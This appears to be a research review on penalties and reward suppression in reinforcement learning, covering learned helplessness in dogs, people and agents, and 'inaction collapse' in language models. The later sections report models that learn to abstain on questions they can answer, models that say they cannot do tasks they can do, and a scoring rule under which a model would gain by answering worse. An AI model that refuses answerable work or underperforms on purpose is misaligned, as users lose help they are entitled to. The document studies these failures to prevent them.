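- For about the first 900 episodes, the agents wandered around and collected plenty of apples. They found no benefit in using the beam and soon stopped.
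- They then became so good at harvesting that they destroyed the stock. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had when acting at random.
- From about episode 1,500, they learned to use the beam against rivals when apples were scarce, and later when apples were more plentiful. The harvest recovered and slightly exceeded its original level.

Perolat and colleagues attribute the recovery to the smaller number of agents in play at any moment, which relieved the pressure on the apples, rather than to the time-outs teaching agents restraint. When they disabled the beam, the agents harvested much less sustainably. In another experiment, only one agent in twelve could use the beam. That agent drove the others out of a territory and harvested there sustainably, collecting more than they did. An agent could therefore receive a time-out for standing near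 food that another agent wanted.

A time-out teaches compliance only if violators receive it more often than compliant agents do. This condition can fail badly when the agents decide whom to punish. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated a rule that permanently removed any agent reported by a peer. In two of three settings, the rule removed compliant language-model agents nearly as fast as offenders.

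Later work on the beam games tries to make punishment follow the offence more closely. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021), each agent trains a classifier to predict which behaviour the rest of the group would punish, and earns an extra reward for punishing that behaviour. It learns to comply from its ordinary reward, by avoiding punishment. The agents learn with an actor-critic method. If the whole group punishes the same behaviour, the losses follow that behaviour more consistently, and the policy gradient reflects a clearer difference between it and the alternatives.

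The frequency of penalties also affects learning. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) considers groups that enforce some rules with no purpose alongside useful ones. It hypothesizes that the purposeless rules can help because they produce more punishments, which give agents more examples of how rules and enforcement work. If a designer suppresses reward for rare violations, the learner sees few examples of what caused the loss, even though each violation may forfeit a lot of reward.

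### Cutting off future reward at the violation

Constraints as Terminations (CaT), the graded method that Chane-Sane and colleagues used on their robot, charges the violating action immediately. With its factor of 1 − δ, which shrinks as the violation grows, the one-step advantage becomes

(1 − δ)(r + γV(s′)) − V(s)

A robot that earns 1 per step with a discount factor of 0.99 has an expected return of 100. If it commits a violation with δ at 0.25, the advantage at that same step is −25. A single violation with δ at about 0.14 reduces its expected return by as much as 15 steps of suppression. The critic needs no window flag, and the end of a batch can't cut off the penalty. CaT's training collected only 24 steps per robot between updates, so many 15-step windows would have run past the end of a batch.

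After the violation, the robot's actions receive normal credit again. If it stays outside its limits, the factors multiply. With δ at 0.25, 42% of the later reward remains after three steps and 32% after four, so recovering one step sooner preserves a third more of that reward.

When several constraints apply, CaT uses only the largest δ. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues note that breaking several limits at once is therefore penalised no more than the worst violation alone. A smaller violation bears no penalty while a larger one continues, so the robot gains nothing by correcting it. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) defends the rule on the grounds that simultaneous violations don't add up to an overwhelming penalty and that designers can add new constraints without adjusting the old ones. CaT also rescales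 each constraint by the largest violations in recent experience, so the penalty still distinguishes between violations when all of them have become small.

Chane-Sane and colleagues tested the policies on a real four-legged robot, with 40 attempts at each of four obstacles. The version that defined the walking task with ordinary rewards succeeded in 79.4% of attempts and exceeded the robot's torque limits 0.5% of the time. Another version turned the task into a constraint, so that failing to follow the commanded speed also reduced future reward. It succeeded in 90.6% of attempts but exceeded the torque limits 1.7% of the time.

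Most of the gap came from climbing stairs sideways, where the version with ordinary rewards succeeded 42.5% of the time and the second version 85%. The version with ordinary rewards often stayed off the stairs, probably because this was an easy way to avoid violations until it was itself counted as one. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest only that the second version explored unsafe behaviour more readily.

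### Ending the episode

When a violation ends the episode, as in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, the violating action loses all the reward that would have followed, and no later actions can be penalised for it. The paper proves that the best policy under early termination is also the best policy for the original constrained task. This holds if the termination reward is low enough that no policy can do better by collecting reward quickly and then violating the constraints than by complying throughout.

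The proof is about the best policy, and an agent early in training can still prefer to end the episode. In one of the paper's tests, a maze with lava, the agent loses 0.1 per step and earns 30 for reaching the goal. An agent that wanders for the full 32 steps without finding the goal scores −3.2. If termination brought no extra penalty, stepping into the lava straight away would score about −0.1, so until the agent found the goal, its best scores would come from stepping into the lava.

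When the rules permit a limited number of violations, the agent needs to track how many remain. The paper therefore describes adding the remaining budget and time to the agent's observations, which serves the same purpose as a window flag. In a simulated driving task, however, treating the first violation as fatal gave higher reward and fewer violations than tracking the budget. The stricter rule links each loss to a single action, which may have made learning easier, but the paper does not test that explanation.

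Early termination can leave an agent with little experience of the environment, because its episodes keep ending near the starting point. To help the agent generalise from this narrow experience, the paper gives it a recurrent network that summarises its recent steps. Early termination with this network succeeded in ten out of ten runs in the easy maze and eight out of ten in the hard one, while the best of the three comparison methods succeeded in four and two. On simulated walking tasks, agents learned to walk with or without the recurrent network when a fall ended the episode, but none did when the episode continued after a fall.

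These tasks had one or a few kinds of violation, unlike the four-legged robot's task, where the all-or-nothing rule failed. Ending the reward stream shows which action is to blame only if the agent regularly gets far enough without a violation to learn what reward a violation forfeits.

### Why a zero-reward ending can teach so little

*Self Punishment and Reward Backfill for Deep Q-Learning* (Bonyadi, Wang and Ziaei, 2020) gives an example from Breakout, an Atari game in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play. The ball is coming down just to the right of the paddle. Moving right saves it and moving left loses the game, but both moves bring an immediate reward of zero.

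A Q-learning agent trains its estimate for each move towards a target. The target is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next move, or the reward alone, which is zero, if the move ends the game. Early in training, the agent's estimates for the next moves may be close to zero. Both targets are then about the same, so the agent's estimates don't reflect that moving left was a mistake.

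The difference appears once the agent has learned that staying in the game is valuable. If it expects a discounted return of 5 from continuing, the target for moving right is close to 5 and the target for moving left is still 0. Bonyadi and colleagues acknowledge that with accurate estimates, the agent would choose correctly without any extra punishment. An actor-critic agent that relies on one-step predictions has the same difficulty at first, but REINFORCE with a baseline learns from the ending as soon as some of its other attempts have earned reward.

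To fix this, they subtracted a constant from the reward whenever a move ended the game. The agent then sees an immediate difference between the two moves, even if all its estimates are zero. They also used a second technique, which spreads each reward backwards over the unrewarded actions before it. After tuning, their strategies improved the tested agents in over 65% of 30 Atari games. That result covers both techniques, so it doesn't show how much the punishment contributed.

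Bonyadi and colleagues also offer a proof that the punishment never changes which policy is better, because every episode ends once and loses the same amount. This holds without discounting, but with discounting a later punishment reduces the return less, so the punishment also favours longer episodes. This helps in Breakout, but it could cause delay in a task that the agent should finish quickly.

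### When several agents pay for one agent's act

A designer may suppress every agent's reward whenever any agent breaks a rule, either because the designer can't tell which one did it or because the group is meant to police itself. Suppose ten agents each break the rule in one round out of ten, independently of one another. An agent that complies still loses its reward in 61% of rounds because another agent broke the rule. Its own choice affects its reward only in the other 39%, and with 50 agents that share falls to 0.6%.

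The average update still points in the right direction, since a violation can only make the penalty more likely. But each agent has a smaller difference in reward to learn from, and the other agents' violations add noise to it. A critic that is given the other agents' actions can remove much of the noise, but it can't restore the difference in rounds where another agent's violation would have triggered the penalty anyway.

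Shared rewards weaken suppression even when the designer punishes only the offender. If the seven players of Clean Up each train on the group's average reward, a loss of 13.9 to the offender lowers the return it trains on by only 2.0. The other six also lose 2.0 each, even if they complied throughout.

The *Melting Pot* experiments compared agents trained on their own reward with "prosocial" agents trained on the group average. The prosocial agents did worse overall, which the paper attributes to shared reward making credit assignment harder and letting lazy agents benefit from the work of others. The exception was Clean Up, a game in which apples stop growing unless somebody leaves the orchard to clean a river. Only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random in it. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) found the same pattern with retuned agents and more games.

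These experiments shared rewards rather than penalties, but the same trade-off should apply. A collective penalty makes sense if the agents can prevent one another's violations, because each agent's behaviour then affects whether the group loses its reward. If they can't, the penalty mostly adds noise to the training of agents that did nothing wrong.

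## Learned helplessness in animals, people and artificial agents

Psychologists trace learned helplessness to a lack of control over outcomes. A reward floor doesn't restore control, because an agent has no more control over a constant 0.1 than over a constant 0. Suppression also seems unlikely to make policy-gradient agents helpless. In the closest available experiment, language models that received rewards regardless of their answers later learned a new task about as fast as models that received no rewards.

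### The dog experiments

In *Effects of Inescapable Shock upon Subsequent Escape and Avoidance Responding*, Overmier and Seligman (1967) strapped dogs into a hammock and gave them electric shocks that they could not stop. A day later they put each dog in a box with two compartments separated by a shoulder-high barrier. In each of ten trials, the lights dimmed, a shock began ten seconds later, and jumping the barrier ended it. One of the eight dogs that had received no earlier shocks never escaped, compared with five of the eight that had received 64 five-second shocks.

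The shocked dogs were physically able to jump, and some crossed the barrier between trials. During the first shock in the box they barked and ran about like any other dog, but they soon fell silent and waited for it to end. Overmier and Seligman tested two explanations. If the dogs had got used to shocks, a stronger shock in the box should have made them jump, but it didn't. The dogs might instead have learned some movement in the hammock that dulled the pain and later got in the way of jumping. To rule this out, they paralysed another group with curare during the hammock shocks, and those dogs later had trouble escaping too.

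This still left open whether the shocks themselves caused the harm or the dogs' inability to stop them. Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, separated the two with three groups of eight dogs. Dogs in the first group could end each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. The second group was "yoked" to the first. Pressing its panels did nothing, and each of its shocks lasted as long as the first group's average for that shock. The third group received no shocks in the hammock.

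| Treatment in the hammock | Average failures to escape in ten trials | Dogs that failed at least nine times |
|---|---|---|
| Shocks the dog could stop | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
| Yoked shocks | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |
| No shocks | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |

The first two groups had received about the same amount of shock, so the difference between them came from whether they could control it. In a second experiment, dogs that first learned to jump the barrier still escaped normally after receiving inescapable shocks.

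The effect varied in duration and did not appear in every dog. Overmier and Seligman found that it had disappeared in dogs first tested after 48 hours. But five of the six yoked dogs that had failed in the box failed every trial again a week later. Maier and Seligman (1976) report in *Learned Helplessness* that about two thirds of some 150 dogs became helpless after inescapable shock, while the rest escaped as well as untreated dogs.

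### What counts as control

Maier and Seligman define control by comparing two probabilities. An outcome is outside an animal's control if, for every action the animal can take,

P(outcome | action) = P(outcome | no action)

Whatever the agent does during a suppression window, it receives 0 with probability 1, or 0.1 with probability 1 if there is a floor. By this definition, the floor replaces one uncontrollable outcome with another.

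The definition covers pleasant outcomes as well as painful ones, and Maier and Seligman expected free food to have a similar effect to inescapable shock. They describe an experiment in which pigeons that had received food regardless of their behaviour were slower to learn to peck a key than pigeons that had worked for it. Critics objected that the pigeons given free food might have learned to stand next to the hopper, and that key pecking was a poor test because it is partly a reflex. A follow-up experiment swapped the tasks, testing the birds on pressing a treadle for food, and again found slower learning after free food. These experiments are the nearest animal parallel to a reward floor, and they do not support the idea that a steady unearned reward protects later learning.

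People showed similar effects. In experiments by Hiroto and Seligman (1975), students who had heard loud noise they could not stop later solved fewer anagrams. Students who had worked on unsolvable problems later failed to stop a noise they could have ended by moving a hand.

### From learned helplessness to learned control

In 2016 Maier and Seligman reversed their explanation, now holding that passivity is an animal's default response to prolonged stress and that animals learn to overcome it when they can stop the shocks. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) sets out the evidence, most of it from rats. Inescapable shock strongly activates serotonin-producing neurons in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small structure in the brainstem. When a rat can stop the shock by turning a wheel, circuits in its prefrontal cortex detect this control and dampen that activity.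 Blocking the dorsal raphe neurons prevents the later passivity, and activating them with drugs produces it without any shock.

The revised theory also explains why the dogs' passivity often faded within days, which was hard to understand if they had learned a lasting fact about the world. The reversal isn't fully settled, and a commentary, *Is Learned Helplessness Learned*, argues that the evidence for it is still insufficient.

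If the revision is right, the dog experiments are a poor guide to how suppressing reward affects an agent. A policy-gradient algorithm has no stress response that makes it passive by default, and when reward is constant, its updates average to zero. The theory's other claim, that experiencing control has a lasting benefit, applies more readily to agents because it depends on learning.

### Lack of control or lack of reward

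Subjects who lose control are usually also rewarded less for effort, so the yoked subjects might have given up because trying was rarely rewarded. Teodorescu and Erev (2014), in *Learned Helplessness and Learned Prevalence*, tried to separate these explanations with a simple game. On each of 100 trials, students chose one of 120 keys on a screen. Choosing a new key lost them 1 point and earned them 11 points with a fixed probability, while reusing a key neither lost nor earned points. For the first 50 trials, half the students were yoked to a partner. They received 11 points whenever the partner earned them, whichever key they chose, but still lost a point for each new key.

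When new keys were rewarded one time in ten, both groups explored less over time, and by the end they chose new keys only about 40% of the time. When new keys were rewarded one time in five, students with control kept exploring on about 70% of trials. The yoked students dropped to about 40% and continued to explore less after they regained control, although the gap was no longer statistically clear in the last 25 trials. When new keys were always rewarded, the yoked students recovered at once.

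Teodorescu and Erev conclude that the frequency of reward for exploring predicts behaviour better than average reward or perceived control. The evidence against average reward is weaker than it looks, because when the probability of reward was one in ten, trying a new key gained only 0.1 points on average, so the students who stopped exploring lost very little.

The condition in which new keys always earned a net gain is the closest to a generous reward floor, because the yoked students received points whenever their partner explored. Once these students regained control, every new key earned them a net 10 points, so they could learn from a single try that exploring was worthwhile. Their quick recovery therefore doesn't show that the earlier steady points protected them.

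A newer experiment again suggests that control matters. In *Causal inference and learned helplessness*, Hew and Bramley had 93 people try to keep a moving value inside a target zone by adjusting two other values that influenced it. Some people trained on a version in which their adjustments had weak and erratic effects. When everyone later had good control, this group made about 4.6 fewer adjustments per 30-step round than the others. The size of the target zone, which affected how often people earned points, made no clear difference to how often they acted. However, the low-control version was also much noisier, so Hew and Bramley could not tell whether the weaker control or the noise caused the effect.

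Neither explanation supports using a floor. The floor gives the agent no control, and it doesn't make exploration succeed more often, because the agent receives the floor for repeating an old action as well as for trying a new one.

### Beliefs about control

In several computational models, helplessness is a belief that an agent carries from one situation to the next. The logic, as summarised in *Internality and the internalisation of failure*, is that uncontrollable environments are not worth exploring because an agent can't reliably exploit what it finds there.

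Such a belief can outlast its cause. Suppose an agent has met ten situations and had control in eight of them. Trying something new uses up 1 unit of reward and returns 2 if the situation is controllable, so the agent keeps trying as long as it expects control at least half the time. After six uncontrollable situations in a row, its estimate has fallen to 8 out of 16. After a seventh it is 8 out of 17, and the agent stops trying. If control then returns, the agent doesn't find out, because it could only learn this by trying.

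Lieder, Goodman and Huys (2013), in *Controllability and Resource-Rational Planning*, apply the same idea to thinking. In their model, mental effort is worth more when the agent believes it has more control. An agent that believes it has little control is less likely to repeat a rewarded choice, as researchers have observed in patients with major depression. *A task-invariant prior explains trial-by-trial active avoidance behaviour* provides some evidence that people hold general beliefs about control. Their expectations about whether costly efforts to avoid a loss would succeed were similar across two tasks and on two occasions.

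The amount of experience may matter a great deal. *Prospective and Pavlovian mechanisms in aversive behaviour* describes a model that keeps a general estimate of control alongside one for each situation. To examine the effect of long exposure, the simulation compares an agent after 500 uncontrollable trials with one after 7,000. Fifteen rounds of suppression would be very little exposure by comparison.

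A basic policy-gradient agent stores only preferences between actions and has no general estimate of how much control it has over its reward. An agent that remembers past rounds could form such an estimate, and so could a language model with a record of them in its prompt. Helplessness is therefore more plausible in those agents. A memory of receiving 0.1 every round would be just as good evidence of lost control as a memory of receiving zero every round.

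### Three tests for an artificial agent

An agent that fails at a task or stops moving is not necessarily helpless. The animal experiments suggest three requirements:

1. The failure must result from a lack of contingency. An agent that receives the same rewards, but earns them through its own actions, should not show it.
2. The failure must persist after the agent's actions affect its reward again.
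3. Acting must be worthwhile at that point. If doing nothing really earns the most reward, an inactive agent has learned its task correctly.

Teodorescu and Erev's game shows why the last two requirements are needed. While the students were yoked, avoiding new keys was the best strategy, because trying one lost them a point and changed nothing else. Avoiding new keys became a mistake only after the students regained control.

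The policy drift that can occur during a suppression window doesn't meet these requirements. Sampling noise makes an action more likely in some runs and less likely in others, whereas helplessness would consistently make agents less active. An entropy bonus makes behaviour more varied, which is the opposite of giving up. The drift is also easy to reverse. In the two-action example with a fixed baseline, about ten steps of normal reward are enough, on average, to offset a typical fall in the probability of A.

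The committal behaviour that Chung and colleagues described looks more like helplessness, because the agent stops trying alternatives. But the agents' rewards still depended on their actions, so a lack of contingency did not cause the behaviour.

Any loss of plasticity after a very long window would also be a different problem, because an easily predicted reward can be enough to cause it.

### Time-out as a comparison

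Parents and teachers also suspend rewards as a punishment, without expecting it to make children helpless. In time-out from positive reinforcement, a child who hits another might have to sit apart from the toys for a few minutes. The time-out follows a particular act, and the child can see when it begins and ends. The child may be unable to end it early, but could have avoided it by not hitting.

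An agent has the same kind of control over a suppression window if the window reliably follows violations that the agent could have avoided. It can't control its reward during the window, but it can prevent the window by avoiding violations. The agent can't use this control if each round is a separate episode, and collective penalties weaken it.

Research on children provides little support for very long time-outs. In 1972 White, Nielsen and Johnson compared time-outs of 1, 15 and 30 minutes for aggression and tantrums among 20 children living in an institution. The 15- and 30-minute time-outs worked about equally well. The one-minute time-out had less consistent effects and worked better for children who had not yet experienced a longer one. In reinforcement learning, suppressing reward for longer also brings diminishing returns, but the reason is that later rewards are discounted.

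### Yoked language models

Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, repeated the yoked experiment with copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. The copies played a game in which they answered A or B twice. One copy in each pair received a reward with probability 0.9 if it answered B and then A, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. Its yoked twin received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Both trained with REINFORCE for 64 updates of eight plays each, and then learned a new version of the game with different answer symbols.

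A third set of copies, used as a reference, received no reward training but still went through 64 updates, because all the copies had the same supervised practice on another game. The table compares how much the copies improved on the new task, in hundredths of a point of expected reward, averaged over eight starting models.

| Comparison | Difference in improvement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
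| Copies with control minus reference copies | 3.81 | 3.29 to 4.34 |
| Yoked copies minus reference copies | 0.56 | −0.22 to 1.50 |
| Copies with control minus yoked copies | 3.24 | 2.38 to 4.09 |

The yoked copies learned at least about as fast as copies that had received no rewards, so they were not helpless. The yoked dogs, by contrast, did far worse than dogs that had received no shocks. Control made the other copies learn faster, as the revised theory would suggest, but gave them no other advantage. In the first eight pairs, both groups reached nearly the maximum score after 16 updates.

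Part of that advantage came from practice, because the copies with control had learned to give the rewarded answers almost every time. In a second experiment, Schulz therefore trained both copies in each pair on the same prewritten answers, with the same number of rewards. The copies whose rewards followed a particular answer still learned a new task faster, with an advantage of 8.67 percentage points in the probability of a correct response.

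The yoked copies appeared passive. Answering B on the first turn brought a deduction of 0.2, to represent the effort of pressing a panel. In the first eight pairs, the yoked copies answered A both times in 2,369 of 4,096 plays, compared with 23 for the copies with control. But their answers did not otherwise affect their rewards, so avoiding the deduction was the best policy, and doing so did not prevent them from learning the next task. An observer who saw only the first game could easily have mistaken this behavior for helplessness.

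The yoked copies' rewards varied, whereas rewards in a suppression window are constant. Schulz's version of REINFORCE subtracts the average score of the other seven plays in a batch from each play's score, so a constant reward of 0 or 0.1 would produce an advantage of zero in a game without costs. A suppressed copy would then receive the same training as a reference copy. This suggests that the main harm of a long window is losing the benefit of rewards that depend on behaviour, and that a floor would not reduce this harm.

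The experiment was limited to small models playing simple games. Schulz also cleared the prompt and reset the optimiser before the new task, so only changes to the weights could carry over. A model whose prompt still included a record of its unrewarded attempts might behave differently.

### Agents that researchers have called helpless

Other researchers have reported learned helplessness in artificial agents, but without the comparison that would identify it. Derhami (2013) studied agents that learned the value of each action with the Sarsa algorithm, using a fuzzy system that estimates those values by blending overlapping rules. When an agent's first actions led to a run of punishments, all the fuzzy system's weights became negative, and the agent learned slowly or not at all. To remedy this, Derhami used a reward function that changes with the number of times the agent has visited a state.

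Overlap between the rules is a more likely cause of the agent's behavior than learned helplessness, because it lets a punishment for one action or situation distort the estimates for others. The punishments were contingent on the agent's actions, and the agent often kept choosing actions that brought more punishment rather than becoming passive. The negative weights alone would not be a problem, because lowering the estimated value of every action equally doesn't change which one ranks highest.

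In *The Agency Circuit*, Shahid (2026) tests agents on a 20 by 20 grid, where they earn 10 points for reaching a goal. A five by five zone in the middle is a trap, where every move brings the same penalty. Over ten runs, a standard DQN agent and a version with a curiosity bonus both tended to get stuck in the trap and had success rates near zero. An agent with an added "helplessness" detector learned to escape and reach the goal.

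In the trap, as in a suppression window, the immediate reward doesn't depend on the action. But the agent could always walk out, and an ordinary step outside the trap carried a penalty of only 0.01, so it never lost control of what happened next. It also couldn't stand still, because its only actions were to move up, down, left or right. The "inaction" in the example Shahid shows was a repetitive loop.

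A simpler explanation is that the agents failed to explore. They had 500 steps to find the goal, and an agent that has never found it has no reason to head there. Running the standard agent on the same grid without the trap would help distinguish the two explanations, but Shahid's four experiments don't include this test. The task description is also inconsistent, since the trap penalty is −0.1 per move in the text but −2.0 in the figure. Crossing five squares would therefore subtract either 0.5 or 10 points, and losing 10 would cancel out the whole reward for reaching the goal. The figure's caption also mentions a graded reward in the open squares, although the text describes a fixed penalty for each step.

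The remedy's success is also hard to interpret. When the detector's score passes 0.8 inside the trap zone, which the designer marked in advance, the program replaces the agent's next move with a random one. It also raises a "control value" that lowers the score. If that value rises to 1, as intended, the published settings keep the score below the threshold for about 320 steps, which allows only one or two random moves per episode. The standard agent's exploration rule already makes one move in ten at random late in training. The base policy doesn't receive the detector's score as an input, so lowering the score can't by itself make that policy more likely to act.

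Shahid suggests that the forced moves restore the agent's belief that its actions matter. Seligman, Maier and Geer did something similar with animals in *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog* (1968), where they cured helpless dogs by repeatedly forcing them to make the movement that ended the shock. But Shahid's program picks a direction at random rather than repeating a response that works.

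DQN and Sarsa learn the values of actions, so even a clear case of helplessness in these agents would not show that a policy-gradient agent behaves the same way. Some agents that researchers call helpless are also making a sensible choice. In *Evolutionary Recurrent Decision Model in Developing Adaptive and Maladaptive Behaviors* (2026), simulated agents stop acting when they predict that every available action will bring a negative outcome beyond their tolerance for risk. The paper describes this as rational. If the predictions are correct, restoring contingency would not make such an agent act, because its actions already have consequences that are bad.

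## When penalties teach an agent to do nothing

An agent may also stop acting because its rewards favour stopping. If penalties make the average reward for acting negative and doing nothing scores zero, the policy gradient favours doing nothing, even on tasks the agent performs well. The result is inaction collapse, in which the agent converges on doing nothing.

Inaction collapse differs from helplessness because the agent never loses control over its reward. It also differs from learning under a flat reward because the gradient initially has a clear direction. But once the agent idles in every attempt, it always earns zero, so its own behaviour has made the reward flat and the gradient disappears.

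Learned helplessness and inaction collapse are easy to confuse. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) uses learned helplessness as a metaphor for chat models that say they can't do tasks that they can do, in areas where training penalised their answers. Those penalties depended on what the models did, so inaction collapse is a closer match.

### When an answer is worth the risk

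Most of the evidence comes from language models that may answer a question or say "I don't know". A common scoring rule gives 1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the model is correct with probability q, answering earns on average

q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ

The expected reward for answering is positive when q, the probability of being right, is above λ/(1 + λ), where λ is the penalty for a wrong answer. With λ at 4.5, a rational model answers only if it is at least 81.8% likely to be right. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) suggests a λ of 100 for medical diagnosis, which raises the threshold to 99%.

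Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) showed in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that a policy gradient can miss this threshold completely. Suppose λ is 4.5, four fifths of the questions are hard, and a model has a 25% chance of answering each hard question correctly and a 95% chance for each easy one.

| Policy | Average reward per question |
|---|---|
| Answer everything | −2.36 |
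| Answer nothing | 0 |
| Answer only the easy questions | 0.145 |

A model can get 94% of the possible improvement just by not answering. If general reluctance is easier to learn than telling easy questions from hard ones, the model will therefore tend to stop answering before it learns to tell them apart.

### Why the KL penalty doesn't prevent the collapse

A KL penalty is supposed to keep the model close to its original behaviour. Let P be the probability of answering, v its log-odds (the logarithm of P/(1 − P)), v₀ the log-odds in the reference copy and β the strength of the penalty. The gradient for v is then

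P(1 − P) × [(1 + λ)q − λ − β(v − v₀)]

The first two terms in the square brackets come from the reward and the last from the KL penalty. The factor P(1 − P) multiplies all three. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and 0.001 when it answers one question in a thousand, so the push towards silence and the pull back towards answering both weaken as the model answers less often.

Suppose that in the example the reference copy answers 88% of questions, β is 0.01 and the model uses the same P for every question. When P has fallen to 0.001, the reward still contributes −2.36 inside the brackets, while the KL penalty contributes only +0.09. The two would balance only after the log-odds had fallen by about 236, which no realistic run would reach.

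The KL penalty is also too small to deter silence. A model that never answers has a KL divergence of ln(1/0.12), or 2.12, which at this β lowers reward by only 0.02. An entropy bonus has the same weakness. A KL penalty measured in the opposite direction would keep the model answering occasionally, because it grows without limit as P approaches zero, but standard language-model training doesn't use it.

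Che and colleagues found three conditions for collapse, and removing any one of them prevents it in the class of models they analysed:

- Answering every question loses reward on average.
- The model decides whether to answer through parameters that all questions share, using a confidence signal with a limited range. With a separate parameter for each question, the model would settle close to the rational rule.
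- Abstaining is an action that the model can choose during training.

The first condition is common. When a knowledge benchmark with a penalty of 1 launched in 2025, only three of more than 36 frontier models scored above zero.

A designer could easily miss the collapse because the average reward rises during it. In the example, it would climb from about −2 towards 0, and Che and colleagues proved that the remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the training time. This reward curve looks like ordinary learning, so the designer would also need to plot how often the model answers to see the collapse.

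### How group normalisation changes the penalty

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can cancel the size of the penalty. If one attempt in a group of eight gives a wrong answer and the other seven abstain, the wrong answer's advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty is 1, 4.5 or 100. If that one answer is correct instead, its advantage is +2.65.

When answers are so rare that a group seldom contains more than one, the effective penalty is 1, whatever penalty the designer chose. The accuracy above which training encourages answering falls from 81.8% to 50%. Training then encourages the model to answer questions it gets right 60% of the time, even though the scoring rule gives those answers an average score of −1.2. On such questions, the answer rate settles at a level that depends on the group size.

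*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in more cases. In any group with only two distinct rewards, the advantages depend on how many attempts earned each reward, not on the size of the gap between them. The size of the penalty affects the advantages only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Such groups were rare in the paper's training runs and became rarer.

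He and colleagues trained a model with a required accuracy in each prompt and larger penalties for stricter requirements. With ordinary GRPO, the model abstained equally often whatever the requirement. They then stopped dividing by the standard deviation and gradually scaled down the rewards for strict requirements. After these changes, the 4-billion-parameter model abstained on about 19% of questions when the required accuracy was 10%, and on about 49% when it was 90%. It still fell short of the strictest requirement, with only about 81% of its answers correct.

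At that strictest setting, the penalty for a wrong answer was nine times the reward for a correct one, yet the model did not stop answering. This may be because training also included lenient requirements under which most answers were rewarded. Dropping the division does not prevent collapse by itself, because Che and colleagues saw full collapse in models trained without it.

Discarding groups whose responses all score the same and sampling replacements doesn't help either. Che and colleagues proved that this leaves the average reward-driven change per sampled response unchanged. Replacing the groups also weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward, because the penalty applies once per update and each update now uses more responses.

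### Models that stopped answering questions they could answer

Che and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on trivia questions with a mixture like the one in the example. The first token of each response had to be one of two symbols, meaning "answer" or "refuse", so they could read the probability of answering directly from the model.

Che and colleagues tracked 500 easy questions held out of training. In all three runs, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, and by step 8,000 it was no higher than 0.00002. The models had not lost the ability to answer correctly, since they were right 94% to 97% of the time throughout when forced to respond.

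Each model's control run omitted the reward-driven updates from the hard questions but kept everything else, including the KL penalty. The median was 1.000 at every check. Penalties on the hard questions had therefore made the model stop answering the easy ones, through the parameters they share. The measured reward gradient was zero at the end of the collapsed runs, compared with 108 in a control run, and the KL gradient in the collapsed runs was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

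A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, eventually recovered in part. It refused more often from the start: when given the option to refuse, it answered only about half of the questions it could answer. In the single run at this size, the median fell to about 0.0001 and stayed there for roughly 6,000 steps, then began to rise after step 6,300 and eventually returned to 1.0. The mean reached only 0.65 because the model still refused many of the easy questions. The control run passed 0.9 within ten steps.

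These results show that the collapse can happen in a full language model, but not how often it happens in practice. Che and colleagues chose the mixture so that answering everything would lose reward, and they tested one family of models with a dedicated refusal symbol.

### Training confidence instead of refusal

The remedy proposed by Che and colleagues is to make the model answer every question during training and also report its confidence c, a number between 0 and 1. The designer applies the threshold only after training, by withholding answers whose confidence is too low. The training score is

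α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how well stated confidence matches results. Its average gradient with respect to c is 2(q − c), which pulls the reported confidence towards the true probability of being right. No factor shrinks this pull as the model becomes less confident.

The reward for correctness, α, has to be large enough. With α at 0, a well-calibrated model that is right 30% of the time scores 0.79, but one that is always wrong and reports zero confidence scores 1, so the model would gain by getting worse at hard questions. Any α above 1 removes this incentive, and Che and colleagues used 2.

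In three runs with the 1.5B model, the share of questions whose confidence cleared the threshold rose from 47% to 78–81%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. A single 7B run ended with 98% of questions above the threshold and 94% accuracy. The confidence came from a small trained readout of the model's internal state, so the results don't show whether confidence stated in words would work as well.

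### When a penalty of 1 is safe

Other researchers have penalised wrong answers without making their models stop answering. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO with rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. On CRAG, a question-answering benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B with access to retrieved documents cut its wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4% and gave more correct ones. On a difficult subset that almost no method could answer, it abstained 84.5% of the time.

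*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used the same rewards but raised the advantage of abstaining when most attempts in the group were wrong and lowered it when most were right. Average accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 72.7% without the adjustment, and the quality of abstention improved on 17 of 31 datasets. Each setting was run only once, for only 20 training steps. Both measures collapsed with a weaker adjustment but not with an intermediate one, which suggests the outcome is quite sensitive to chance.

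Che and colleagues see no contradiction with their theory. Both teams used a penalty of 1, so there was no larger penalty for group normalisation to erase. Answering may also have earned a positive reward on average in their training data, particularly with retrieved documents. A rising reward also doesn't show that a model has avoided the collapse.

The second explanation fits the published figures well. With a penalty of 1, answering increases the expected reward if more than half of the answers are right. The table adds results from *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which trained models with the same rewards on Natural Questions (NQ), a set of factual questions.

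| Model and test | Share of answers correct before training | Correct responses, before → after | Abstentions after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, CRAG with documents | 56% | 49.0% → 50.4% | 32% |
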